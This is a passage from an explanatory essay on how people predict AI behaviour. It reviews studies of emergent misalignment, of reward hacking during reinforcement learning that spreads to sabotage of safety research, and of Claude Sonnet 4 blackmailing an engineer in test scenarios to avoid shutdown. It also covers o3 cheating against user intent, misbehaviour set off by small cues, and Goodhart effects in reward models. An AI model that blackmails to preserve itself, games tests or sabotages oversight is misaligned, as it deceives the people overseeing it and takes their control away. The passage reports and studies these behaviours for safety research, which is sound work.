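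Malicious training examples may not be necessary. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this kind of research, reports fine-tuning one model on harmless aesthetic preferences and another on scatological ones. Of their coherent answers, 5.88% and 4.52% were misaligned, similar to the 4.01% that another study found after training on insecure code. A defender of the persona selection account could say that people with off-putting tastes also tend to enjoy shocking others, but the account is of little use for prediction if any odd trait can count as a sign of bad character.

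Fine-tuning may also damage a model. Nearly a quarter of the 1,200 answers from the model with aesthetic preferences were too incoherent to count. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that training on insecure code partly destroys a model's ability to represent different characters. When researchers prompted models to play various characters, the models' internal activity varied along fewer dimensions after training on insecure code than before it or after training on secure code. If the proposal is right, imagining the model as a single malicious person will miss some of what has changed.

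### Permission to cheat

Fine-tuning on bad examples is artificial, but models can also learn to misbehave through reinforcement learning. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests went on to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety research. When the training instructions described the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but did not develop the other misbehaviour. Anthropic compares this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying.

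Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both results with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning until it cheated almost every time. They then tested it in other situations, including one where it could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. The models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined scale where higher is worse. Models that had been told during training that cheating was acceptable scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from telling the models they tested that cheating was acceptable, so the method may not work for all models.

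Jose and Stastny then tried giving the permission in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, held to this view when challenged and approved more of its own cheating. By the persona selection rule, cheating should no longer have indicated a bad character. Yet after the same reinforcement learning, these models scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and all of them did worse than every cheating model trained without the documents.

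The researchers suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one, such as the link between cheating and other wrongdoing. In a further experiment, they used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical stances, and models that then learned to reward hack adopted those stances. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on beforehand.

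Interviewing the model would have misled a forecaster here. A person who sincerely thinks an act is harmless can do it without feeling corrupted, so the forecaster would have inferred from the model's stated opinions that learning to cheat would do little further harm. That forecast would have been wrong about both the direction and the size of the change.

### Ethical advice and blackmail

Good behaviour can also carry over from one situation to another. Anthropic had found that Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes acted badly as an agent in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe their attempts to correct this. In their tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the model misbehaved an average of 22% of the time.

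They first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values. In a third set of examples, users described dilemmas of their own and the assistant gave them careful advice. This set reduced the rate to roughly 1% with 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words), while examples close to the test took about 85 million tokens to match that. Training on the advice also improved the model's results on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

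A forecaster using the persona selection account could have expected this, since someone who gives thoughtful ethical advice seems unlikely to commit blackmail. But many advisers fail to follow their own advice, so imagining a person could also have supported the opposite forecast. The result also depended on details that a forecaster would not think of by imagining a wise adviser. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution as the last step in preparing the examples, and without that step the rate was 19%.

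In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving admirably also cut the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%, though few of the stories resembled the tests. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude Sonnet 4 had treated the dilemmas as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories usually do. In one test, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the better behaviour was partly specific to the Claude character.

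Most of Anthropic's safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations. Adding descriptions of software tools to these conversations, and varying the instructions, made the model improve faster on the tests, even though it never needed the tools. This is hard to explain by imagining the model as a person, since an honest person would not become more honest because unneeded tools were available. The tools probably helped by making the training more like the situations in which the model later had to behave well.

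### Different behaviour after small changes

A person's character is fairly stable across settings that differ only in trivial ways. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether the same is true of fine-tuned models. They trained GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but it did so 4.3% of the time when asked how to make one in the maritime industry. It also gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but never to someone bored on a road trip.

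They found a larger effect with insecure code. GPT-4o trained on a mix of 90% insecure code examples and 10% helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When both were instructed to format their answers as Python code, this model gave misaligned answers 25% of the time, and a model trained with only 20% insecure code gave them 22.3% of the time. A developer who asked only the standard questions would have concluded that the helpful conversations had solved the problem.

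The earlier cures may have been less complete than they seemed. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples, but Dubiński and colleagues found that models could still misbehave in response to coding cues after 10,000 such examples. Training on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes had also seemed not to cause misalignment, but GPT-4.1 trained this way became misaligned when test questions contained similar wording. After training that described bad behaviour as acceptable, even instructions with the opposite meaning could trigger misalignment if they had a similar form. Training on the model's own answers made this rarer but did not eliminate it.

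Dubiński and colleagues describe the results as "conditional personas". The idea of a character still applies, but it is less useful to someone who doesn't know which cue will bring out which character. Experience with people is little help in guessing the cues, because nobody would expect a mention of fish to make a kind colleague cruel.

Evidence from Anthropic's own models is another reason to doubt that character training carries over reliably. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey makes this criticism as a co-author of the persona selection account. Kutasov and colleagues' results fit the same description, since their examples closest to the test helped least elsewhere. They did find that the benefits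 of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but Jose and Stastny cite work by Korbak and colleagues in which the effects of similar training often did not survive further training.

### Knowing human values and acting on them

Yudkowsky and others at his institute had stressed how complex human values are and how hard it would be to specify them to a machine. In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that this part of the problem had turned out to be easier than they had suggested, because GPT-4 could already judge whether an outcome was good about as well as most people could. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes.

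Yudkowsky replied that his institute had always been concerned with an AI's preferences, and that putting something into an AI's preferences is different from putting it into its predictions. A swindler, for example, may understand honesty very well, and needs to in order to imitate it.

A defender of Yudkowsky's position argued that training might give an AI accurate beliefs without making it care about people. False beliefs about chemistry lead to failed predictions, and the faulty reasoning behind them will probably cause errors in other subjects too, but an AI that cares nothing for human welfare can be just as good at chemistry. A critic answered that training corrects whatever developers choose to score. If half of the training examples reward considerate behaviour, training penalises inconsiderate answers as surely as false ones. The defender replied that an AI that wanted only to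 calculate digits of pi could still behave considerately if it believed that pleasing its developers would help it calculate more digits.

Very different aims can earn the same score, as with the AI that painted barns, but this does not show that training is likely to produce an AI devoted to pi. Training on human writing makes such an alien goal less plausible, because it would have to come from something other than the characters depicted in the text.

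The defender also said that an AI with half of human values would have no tendency to acquire the other half, whereas its abilities tend to improve together. Later experiments count against the claim about values, at least for language models. Models trained to write insecure code also became hostile, and models trained to give ethical advice blackmailed less. Presumably these traits are learned together because they occur together in human writing. The critic instead expected an AI's values to become more complete because feedback becomes more detailed as training goes on, so that a model that has learned not to lie can then learn the exceptions.

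Yudkowsky's distinction still holds. o3 described its plans to cheat as contrary to the user's intention, yet kept making them. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on documents about the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn a description of Claude's values more completely than it adopts them.

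But Barnett was right that an AI's understanding of values is useful before the AI acts on them, because developers can use that understanding in training. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail itself, but it understood the constitution well enough to rewrite the advice examples with answers that nearly eliminated blackmail in the model trained on them.

Even if today's models have mostly good values, later ones may not. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub calls most current models "pretty well aligned". The researcher would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what a typical human would want after the same reflection, but is seriously worried about future models.

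### When to imagine a character

Imagining a character is a reasonable way to predict a language model's behaviour when human writing contains many examples of how such a character behaves in such a situation, and when later training has consistently reinforced that character. Both conditions hold when a user tells a chatbot about a bereavement, so the user can expect condolences. The prediction becomes less reliable if the training examples would fit several characters, or if the situation contains cues that training has linked to bad behaviour. The method cannot predict some mistakes, such as models' claims that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, which no mathematically able person would make. Anthropic attributes this mistake to the model's limited ability to portray the character.

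Reinforcement learning may weaken the method further, because it reinforces any behaviour that earns a high score, whether or not a character in human writing would act that way. Anthropic imagines a chatbot trained to keep users engaged. The model could learn to switch between characters until one held the user's attention. Each character might be sincere and none would want to prolong the conversation, yet the system as a whole would behave as if it wanted to. A forecaster who understood each character would still fail to predict this behaviour.

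Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests that later training already affects more than the Assistant's own lines. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to toss a coin. Heads meant the model would solve a probability problem, and tails meant it would help poison a city's water supply. Asked to continue the message, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many such pairs of tasks, the version with only pretraining typically gave each result about half the time. Later training had shifted the model's prediction towards the result the Assistant would prefer. This is very close to the mistake Yudkowsky describes in people.

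Anthropic expects that greatly expanding later training could give a model goals that belong to no character. Such training grew substantially during 2025, and Anthropic's researchers did not find their account becoming less useful, though they describe this as an intuition. It may also become harder to check whether a motive imagined for a model is its real one. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

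How much weight to give the imagined character therefore depends on how the model learned the behaviour. Human writing is a good guide to how a model will talk about grief, but what its reinforcement learning rewarded is a better guide to how it will handle a hard coding task with a loophole in the tests, because o3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero were trained on the same kind of human writing as models that hardly ever cheated.

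## People asked to predict a chatbot's choices

Yudkowsky had to infer the biologists' preferences from their mistake. Researchers can test the habit more directly by comparing what people would choose themselves with what they predict a chatbot will choose. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

In January 2025 the researchers recruited 300 people in the United States through an online platform. Each person made nine economic choices, such as how much to bet, how much to give to another participant and whether to cooperate with someone in a game. They played for tokens worth a dollar per thousand. The researchers then explained that a chatbot had answered the same problems thousands of times on behalf of a user, and showed participants the instructions it had received. For each problem, participants earned another 100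 tokens, or ten cents, if they predicted the chatbot's average choice to within 10%.

### Expecting the AI to choose as people do

Participants might expect the AI to choose as people generally do, and each might also expect it to match their own choices. A group can show one tendency without the other, so He and colleagues measured them separately. For instance, if everyone predicted the human average, their own tastes would not affect their predictions.

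The first measure compares how far the average prediction was from people's own choices and from the AI's. One problem asked how many of 100 tokens to give to a randomly chosen participant. People gave 27.27 on average and predicted the AI would give 31.68, but it gave 48.94. Their prediction was therefore 4.41 tokens from their own behaviour and 17.26 from the AI's. Dividing the first distance by the sum of the two gives 4.41/21.67, or 0.20. A score of 0 means the average prediction matched people's own choices, and 1 means it matched the AI's. Scores for the nine problems ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the average predictions were always much closer to human behaviour.

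The second measure is how much participants' predictions varied with their own choices. In the same problem it was 0.35, so a participant who gave 10 more tokens than another typically predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 more. This link was positive in all nine problems, even though everyone was predicting the same number from the same instructions.

| Problem | People's choice | Their prediction | GPT-4o's choice | Closeness to the AI | Link to own choice |
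|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give away some of 100 tokens | 27.27 | 31.68 | 48.94 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| The same, but the recipient gets double | 28.92 | 32.61 | 64.02 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Bet some of 100 tokens on a 35% chance of tripling them | 31.99 | 36.48 | 11.77 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Bet some of 200 tokens on a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times as many | 91.80 | 96.84 | 123.10 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma (% of the time) | 57.33 | 51.17 | 10.08 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

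Participants underestimated how strongly GPT-4o would respond to better odds. Each token wagered returns 1.05 tokens on average in the first bet and 1.25 in the second. GPT-4o bet 12% of its tokens on the first and 62% on the second, while participants bet 32% and 46%. They predicted that the AI's response would be about as weak as their own.

Participants might have repeated numbers they had entered minutes earlier, so He and colleagues added a problem that participants had not faced, in which the AI divided 200 tokens. Those who had been more generous in the earlier giving problems also predicted more generosity from the AI, but their bets were only weakly related to their predictions. People seem to project a trait such as generosity, although some could have doubled an answer they remembered.

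GPT-4o gave away more than people predicted in every giving problem. Predicting an AI's choice by imagining one's own can therefore underestimate its generosity, which means that projection is not the same as optimism. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, people expected the AI to cooperate about half the time, but it did so a tenth of the time.

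The giving problems are an imperfect illustration, however, because the chatbot was giving away the user's own tokens. A participant who kept 73 tokens might have wanted the chatbot to keep 73 as well, rather than give away more. When a chatbot acts on someone's behalf, what that person would do and what they would like it to do are nearly the same, and this experiment can't separate them.

### Predicting other people

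In September 2025, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted other people's average choices instead of an AI's. Projection was about as strong as before. Averaged over the nine problems, the link between participants' own choices and their predictions was 0.87 times as strong for the AI as for humans.

The predictions about humans were much more accurate. This group gave away 20.13 of 100 tokens and predicted 23.93, an error of about 4 tokens, compared with 17 for predictions about the AI. In the prisoner's dilemma, their error was one percentage point, compared with 41. The two groups differed somewhat in age and other respects, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap. People can predict the behaviour of a population similar to themselves fairly well from their own choices, because individual errors in opposite directions mostly cancel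 out.

Some projection onto other people is also reasonable. A participant's own choice is one observation of how people behave, and it should shift the forecast a little if the participant knows nothing else. It is much weaker evidence about GPT-4o, so one would expect people to rely on it much less when predicting GPT-4o's choices. Bonezzi (2022) proposes that people project their own understanding of decision-making onto humans more than onto algorithms. If so, the difference was small in these problems.

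### Experience, other models and other players

People who used AI at least two days a week projected about as much as the rest, and their predictions were no more accurate. Participants who had used a text chatbot before projected slightly more than those who had not. These comparisons rely on self-reported habits, and nobody trained a randomly chosen group of participants to test whether their predictions improved. The 11% who copied text from the page, possibly to consult a chatbot, made errors about 15% smaller.

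The closeness scores depend heavily on which AI the researchers used for comparison. They used GPT-4o, although participants did not know this. For the same problems, He and colleagues also collected answers from three other models. When asked how many of 100 tokens to give away, the smaller GPT-4o-mini gave 31.39, almost exactly what people had predicted. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 88.86 and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave nothing, so no single forecast could have been right about all four models. The link between a person's own choice and their prediction does not depend on which AI is used, because it is calculated without any AI choices.

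All four models are now old, and GPT-4o had to answer without first writing out its reasoning. The participants all lived in the United States, and most decisions involved less than 20 cents. People might think harder about an AI that managed their savings. He and colleagues expect self-projection to continue with newer models, but leave open whether those models will behave more as people expect.

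According to a mathematical model in the same paper, improving an AI could harm people who overestimate how closely it matches their preferences. Suppose someone would miss the best choice by 5 tokens when deciding alone, and perceives only a fifth of an AI's error. An AI that misses by 30 tokens seems to miss by 6, so this person decides alone. If developers improve the AI until it misses by 24, it seems to miss by only 4.8. The person then lets it decide, and misses by 24 tokens instead of 5.

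People do not always treat an AI as another human. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a game in which three players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3. If everyone reasons the game through and expects the others to do the same, everyone picks zero. The students picked 29 on average against other students but 23 against ChatGPT and Claude, and the share who picked zero rose from 4% to 15%. Most of those who picked zero against the chatbots said they expected the chatbots to reason their way to zero, and several expected the chatbots to cooperate.

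Both chatbots had picked 50. Any number below 50 would have beaten them, so the mistake did not hurt the students' results. The students always played against humans first, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after excluding the one session that began with the human version of this game, so practice may explain part of the difference. Even so, some students clearly pictured the chatbots as ideal reasoners instead of human players, which was no more accurate.

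Building the AI around a particular person may not solve the problem. In Fell (2026), *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, 12 people in the United Kingdom helped design AI agents to represent their views on household energy. Most came to feel that their agent represented them well, and some thought it expressed their preferences better than they could. When Fell gave the people and their agents the same new questions, agreement was mixed, and the agents' answers were more alike and more decisive than the people's. The result is only suggestive with so few participants, but helping to design an agent may increase people's trust in it faster than it improves the agent's accuracy.

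### From one correct answer to the next

A forecaster can also project human patterns of ability onto a chatbot. If a person solves a calculus problem, it is reasonable to assume they can add. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, tested whether such inferences work for language models. They asked people how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, showed them its answer to another question, and let them revise their estimate. This produced 18,972 examples from 79 kinds of task.

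For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. A small language model could learn to predict the changes they did make. Vafa and colleagues used that model to estimate where people would expect each of eight AI systems to succeed. For users who would rely on an answer they thought more likely right than wrong, GPT-4's successes matched these expectations better than any other system's. For users who needed to be 99% sure, GPT-4 came last with a score of 0.379, while Alpaca, a much weaker system, came first with 0.392. That gap is small and rests on simulated beliefs, but it suggests that a capable model can make people too confident about questions it will get wrong.

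In one example, Llama 2 correctly worked out who was playing where after several footballers had swapped positions, then failed a nearly identical puzzle. A smaller test with chemistry and logic questions compared participants' predictions about AI systems with their predictions about people, without telling them which they were judging. Participants' confidence was a better guide to whether a human would answer correctly than to whether an AI would.

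Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found a similar pattern with a different method. They gave ChatGPT 414 school mathematics problems and found no relation between how hard a problem was for people and whether ChatGPT solved it. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on the problems that people found hard. Difficulty affected these predictions about half as much as it affected their predictions of a human's performance, so they partly allowed for the difference, but not enough.

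Projection made some participants too pessimistic. In a second experiment, parents saw answers in which a real parenting chatbot had misunderstood the question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, neither advice on where to install one nor advice on baby food helps, but a person might more easily make the first mistake. When the errors were less human, 39% of participants chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% when the errors were more understandable. Most of the chatbot's answers were in fact very useful.

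In another of their experiments, making the AI seem less human helped participants decide when to use it. Participants repeatedly assigned easy and hard problems to a human or an AI and saw the results. The best policy was to use the AI only for problems that humans found hard. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 55% of participants ended up with this policy, compared with 73% when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

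Researchers can make the same mistake when they use language models in place of human subjects. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that a model may correctly define a metaphor but then fail to recognise one, which would be strange in a person.

### Whether wishing changes a forecast

None of these experiments changed what people wanted to happen. To test for wishful forecasting, researchers have to vary people's wishes while keeping the facts the same. Krizan and Windschitl's 2007 review, *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, found only 17 reports of studies that had done this for outcomes beyond participants' control.

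They excluded the much larger body of evidence that people expect what they want. Before the 1932 American presidential election, for example, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters and 73% of Herbert Hoover's predicted that their own candidate would win. Wishful thinking could explain this, but so could information about a candidate that affects both whom voters like and whom they expect to win. Some people also come to support whoever seems likely to win.

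In the classic experiment, published by Marks in 1951, children said whether they expected to draw a picture card from a pack. Picture cards won them a point in some packs and lost them a point in others. When only a tenth of the cards were pictures, almost half the children expected one if it would win a point, and none did if it would lose one. Adults showed a much weaker effect. In a repetition with students, they predicted a marked card 61% of the time when it won points and 48% of the time when it lost them.

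Krizan and Windschitl combined results from 12 groups of adults in games of chance and found that the odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when people wanted it. If half of them would predict an unwelcome card, about 69% would predict the same card when it was welcome. But when researchers asked for a probability or a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no, the average effect was practically zero (0.01 standard deviations).

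The difference probably comes from the task. Someone who knows that half the cards are marked can say the probability is 50%, whatever they hope for. If they have to say yes or no, both answers are equally likely to be right, so they may as well choose the one they hope for. The large effect on yes-or-no predictions may therefore reveal little about what people believe.

More realistic events, such as darts matches and stock market movements, are closer to the forecasts that worried Yudkowsky. For these, the average effect on probability judgements was small, at 0.20 standard deviations, and only four of seven experiments found a significant effect. In Krizan and Windschitl's own experiment, people were too optimistic about a teammate's chances in easy quiz categories and too pessimistic in hard ones, so they showed no overall bias towards the result they wanted. Wishful forecasting is thus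 strong and consistent only for yes-or-no guesses in games of chance. The evidence for self-projection is more consistent, since He and colleagues found it in all nine of their problems, with both AI and human targets.

Wishes may influence predictions more outside the laboratory. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people restrain their wishful thinking when they know the outcome will soon prove them right or wrong. Nobody tested the biologists' ideas about restrained predators in this way for more than a decade, and many forecasts about advanced AI are equally hard to check in advance. Participants in the card experiments also knew every possible outcome before predicting, so those experiments cannot show how often forecasters overlook an outcome, as the biologists overlooked cannibalism.

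Later research has not settled whether desire itself makes people optimistic. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), who called the question controversial, studied football fans' predictions over a season. The fans were as optimistic about their preferred teams after four months as after four weeks. The researchers compared fans with different preferences and games between different teams, and concluded that desire caused the optimism. They could not assign favourite teams at random, so this is weaker evidence of cause than a card experiment, but it concerns outcomes that people already cared about without being paid to. The fans had also seen their teams' results week after week, whereas chatbot users rarely find out how well they would have predicted an answer.

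## What decides whether preferences predict the outcome

Football fans who expect their team to win are sometimes right, and so are chatbot users who expect a chatbot to choose as they would. The reliability of such a forecast depends on how closely the forecaster's preferences match the selection criterion. The closeness of that match varies greatly across the eight cases.

| Case | Forecast | Selection criterion | How human preferences entered | Result |
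|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators short of prey | They breed less | Surviving offspring | Only where an experimenter chose which groups bred | Beetles selected for small populations ate more young; viruses evolved restraint when migration was local |
| Sex ratios | More sons when more mothers share a patch | Gene copies in later generations | Not at all | Direction and rough size correct |
| Food in famines | Merchants supply the hungriest | Profit | Through what buyers could pay | Little grain for people without money |
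| Coding agents | Working code | Passing tests | Through the choice of tests | Mostly honest work, with more cheating on hard tasks |
| Chatbots trained on approval | Helpful, honest answers | Predicted or actual ratings | Through the ratings | More helpful answers, but also flattery |
| Human aims | People try to spread their genes | Gene copies in later generations | Not at all | Love, friendship and contraception |
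| Models trained on human writing | They act like a familiar character | Accurate prediction, then reward | Through the text and later training | Often correct, but small cues can change the character |
| GPT-4o's economic choices | It chooses much as people do | Accurate prediction, then reward | Through the text and later training | It gave away more and cooperated less |

Human preferences had no effect on the sex ratios Hamilton studied, but he predicted them well by working out which ratio natural selection favours. Whether human preferences influence what a process optimises for matters only to someone who forecasts by asking what people would want.

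Where people's preferences could influence the criterion being optimised, only some of those preferences did. Merchants responded to hunger only when hungry people could pay for food. Thumbs-up ratings recorded users' momentary approval, not their considered preferences. A forecaster therefore has to work out which preferences affect the criterion and whose they are.

Most people approve of love and friendship, which natural selection produced without being guided by what anybody wanted. Their approval is poor evidence that selection tends to produce good things, because selection also produced the feelings they use to judge love and friendship.

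Circumstances that nobody arranged for the purpose can also make a criterion match a preference. For example, local migration favoured restraint in Kerr's viruses.

### Selecting by an imperfect criterion

Suppose every reachable outcome has two scores, one for how well it meets the selection criterion and one for how well it fits the forecaster's preferences. Both scores are normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation, *r*, is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

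An outcome's preference score *P* then depends on its criterion score *C* as follows:

*P* = *rC* + √(1 − *r*²) × *E*

Here *E* stands for everything that affects the preference score but is unrelated to the criterion. It averages 0, even among outcomes selected for a high *C*. So if a process keeps the best of *N* outcomes by the criterion, the expected preference score of the outcome it keeps is *r* times the expected highest criterion score. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) gives the general formula and credits it to David and Galambos.

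The highest of *N* standard normal scores averages about (0.2069 ln ln *N* + 0.942)<sup>4</sup>, according to Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. For 1,000 outcomes, this gives 3.24.

| Outcomes searched | Expected highest criterion score | Preference score if *r* = 0.5 | If *r* = 0 | If *r* = −0.5 |
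|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0 | −1.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 2.43 | 0 | −2.43 |

A preference score of 1.62 is better than about 95% of the outcomes, so a criterion that correlates only moderately with people's preferences can still produce a good result for them. With *r* at −0.5, the result is worse than about 95% of the outcomes, even though the process does not optimise for harm.

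The model also quantifies anthropomorphic optimism. Someone who assumes the process will return their own favourite among the 1,000 outcomes expects a preference score of 3.24, but the average result is 1.62 when *r* is 0.5. Searching a million outcomes improves the average result, but it also widens the gap between expectation and result from 1.62 to 2.43.

To estimate *r*, a forecaster can take random pairs of reachable outcomes and count how often the criterion and the preference favour the same one. In this model they agree on a share ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π of the pairs, which is two thirds when the correlation is 0.5. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66. If one contractor picked the best of 1,000 answers, another would then rate it about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean.

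The pairs have to come from outcomes that the process can reach. The answer also depends on whose preferences the forecaster uses. In a market, the Negishi weights make the correlation high for a rich buyer and low for a destitute one.

### Whether neutral processes lead to disaster

If *r* is 0, the model predicts a typical reachable outcome, which may be harmless or bad. A lottery picks winners without regard to hair colour, so its winners have ordinary hair, which is harmless. Random changes to a working program are also made without regard to what its users want, but many of these changes break it. A forecast of disaster from a neutral process therefore needs a further premise, that either typical outcomes or the extreme outcomes a strong search finds are bad.

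Extremes can be bad even when the correlation is 0. Suppose a diner likes soup of average saltiness best and dislikes too little salt as much as too much. If *C* is saltiness, the diner's preference score could be (1 − *C*²)/√2, which also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Saltiness and preference are then uncorrelated, because the two halves of the curve cancel out. But the saltiest of 1,000 soups scores about −6.8 on average. The formula with *r* does not apply because the relationship is curved. Many things people care about, such as temperature or the dose of a medicine, also have a best value somewhere in the middle.

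In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky defends a much broader premise, that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, so it replays one excellent experience forever. Another mind enjoys the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend but never does either. Yudkowsky claims there is more than one value whose omission would do this much damage, but not that this is true of every value.

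In his examples, he treats value as something like a product, so if one factor is zero, the whole is zero. If value were a sum of ten equal parts, reducing one part to zero would remove only a tenth of the total. People seem to have values of both kinds. A life without music is poorer but still worth living, while a universe with no one to experience anything might be worth nothing, no matter how many discoveries its machines made.

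One critic replies that boredom is more than a human quirk, because almost any agent benefits from learning new things. Yudkowsky anticipates this objection in his essay. An agent that explores only to find the best option will stop once further exploration is no longer worthwhile, and will then repeat the best option it has found. Humans still get bored after that point. The critic is right that some things people value, such as accurate knowledge, would be useful to minds with very different goals, but those minds need not value them for their own sake.

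In the traditional argument, as Katja Grace's *But exactly how complex and fragile* describes it, people find it hard to write down the future they want, and even a small mistake would make most futures that fit the description worthless. But developers can have an AI learn values from examples instead of writing them down, as Barnett argued of GPT-4. The AI is then less likely to lack an understanding of something as familiar as boredom, though its aims could still leave boredom out.

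The damage an omission does also depends on how strongly the process optimises. A recommendation system with a crude measure of what people enjoy can do little harm when it chooses among ten films, but more when it chooses among millions of videos for hours every day. Even then, a society that had prepared for such systems might limit their influence.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a theorem about agents that are rewarded only for outcomes. Under the theorem's conditions, random behaviour is harmless. For example, an untrained robot falls over. But a highly capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains enough information about what the designers want. The proxy needs roughly the information required to pick out a safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives the designers must provide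 because most outcomes turn out to be unattainable.

In the theorem's simplest case, outcomes are either safe or unsafe. Suppose that one outcome in 1,000 is safe, that each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and that the designers want at least an even chance of a safe result. The theorem then requires at least 4 million bits. That is half a megabyte, about the length of a novel, and designers could supply it.

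Marklund and colleagues conclude that the requirement would be prohibitive because specifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes. But finding any safe outcome takes less information than specifying one exactly, and the more common safe outcomes are, the less it takes. Their main theorem also assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. They extend it to groups of similar outcomes, but still assume that learning about one group reveals nothing about the others. The proof makes the premise behind a forecast of catastrophe precise, but whether safe outcomes are that rare is an open question.

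### When more selection makes things worse

A criterion may agree with people's preferences among ordinary outcomes but fail among extreme ones. Suppose a kitchen scale is accurate except that once in 200 weighings it adds a kilogram. If a cook weighs ten apples and keeps the one with the highest reading, the fault has only a 5% chance of affecting any of them, so the cook usually gets the heaviest apple. With 1,000 apples, the fault affects about five, and the cook keeps the heaviest of those five. On average, that apple weighs less than the heaviest of ten, so the wider search gives a worse result.

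*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a similar example with a language model. The model gives each of two ordinary answers 49% of the time and a third, unacceptable answer 2% of the time. The reward ranks the two ordinary answers correctly but gives its highest score to the third. Across the model's original answers, higher rewards generally go with better answers, but strong training on the reward makes the rare bad answer the usual one.

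*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how the result depends on the size of rare errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper treats an answer's reward as its true value plus an error. If the errors are independent of the value and "light-tailed", meaning that very large ones are extremely rare, selecting for higher rewards keeps raising the true value. If the errors are "heavy-tailed", very large ones are more common, and the highest rewards may come almost entirely from errors. In that case, the average true value falls back to what it was without any selection, and "catastrophic" refers only to this loss of all the benefit.

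Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. A model can raise its average reward to any level by giving hugely overrated answers so rarely that its overall behaviour hardly changes.

They then tested two public reward models, whose rewards looked mostly light-tailed. A search for text with unusually high rewards found only strings that a normal chatbot would almost never write. Using the highest-scoring one in just 1% of answers would have incurred a large penalty for very little extra reward. They could not search all possible text, so rarer and larger errors may exist.

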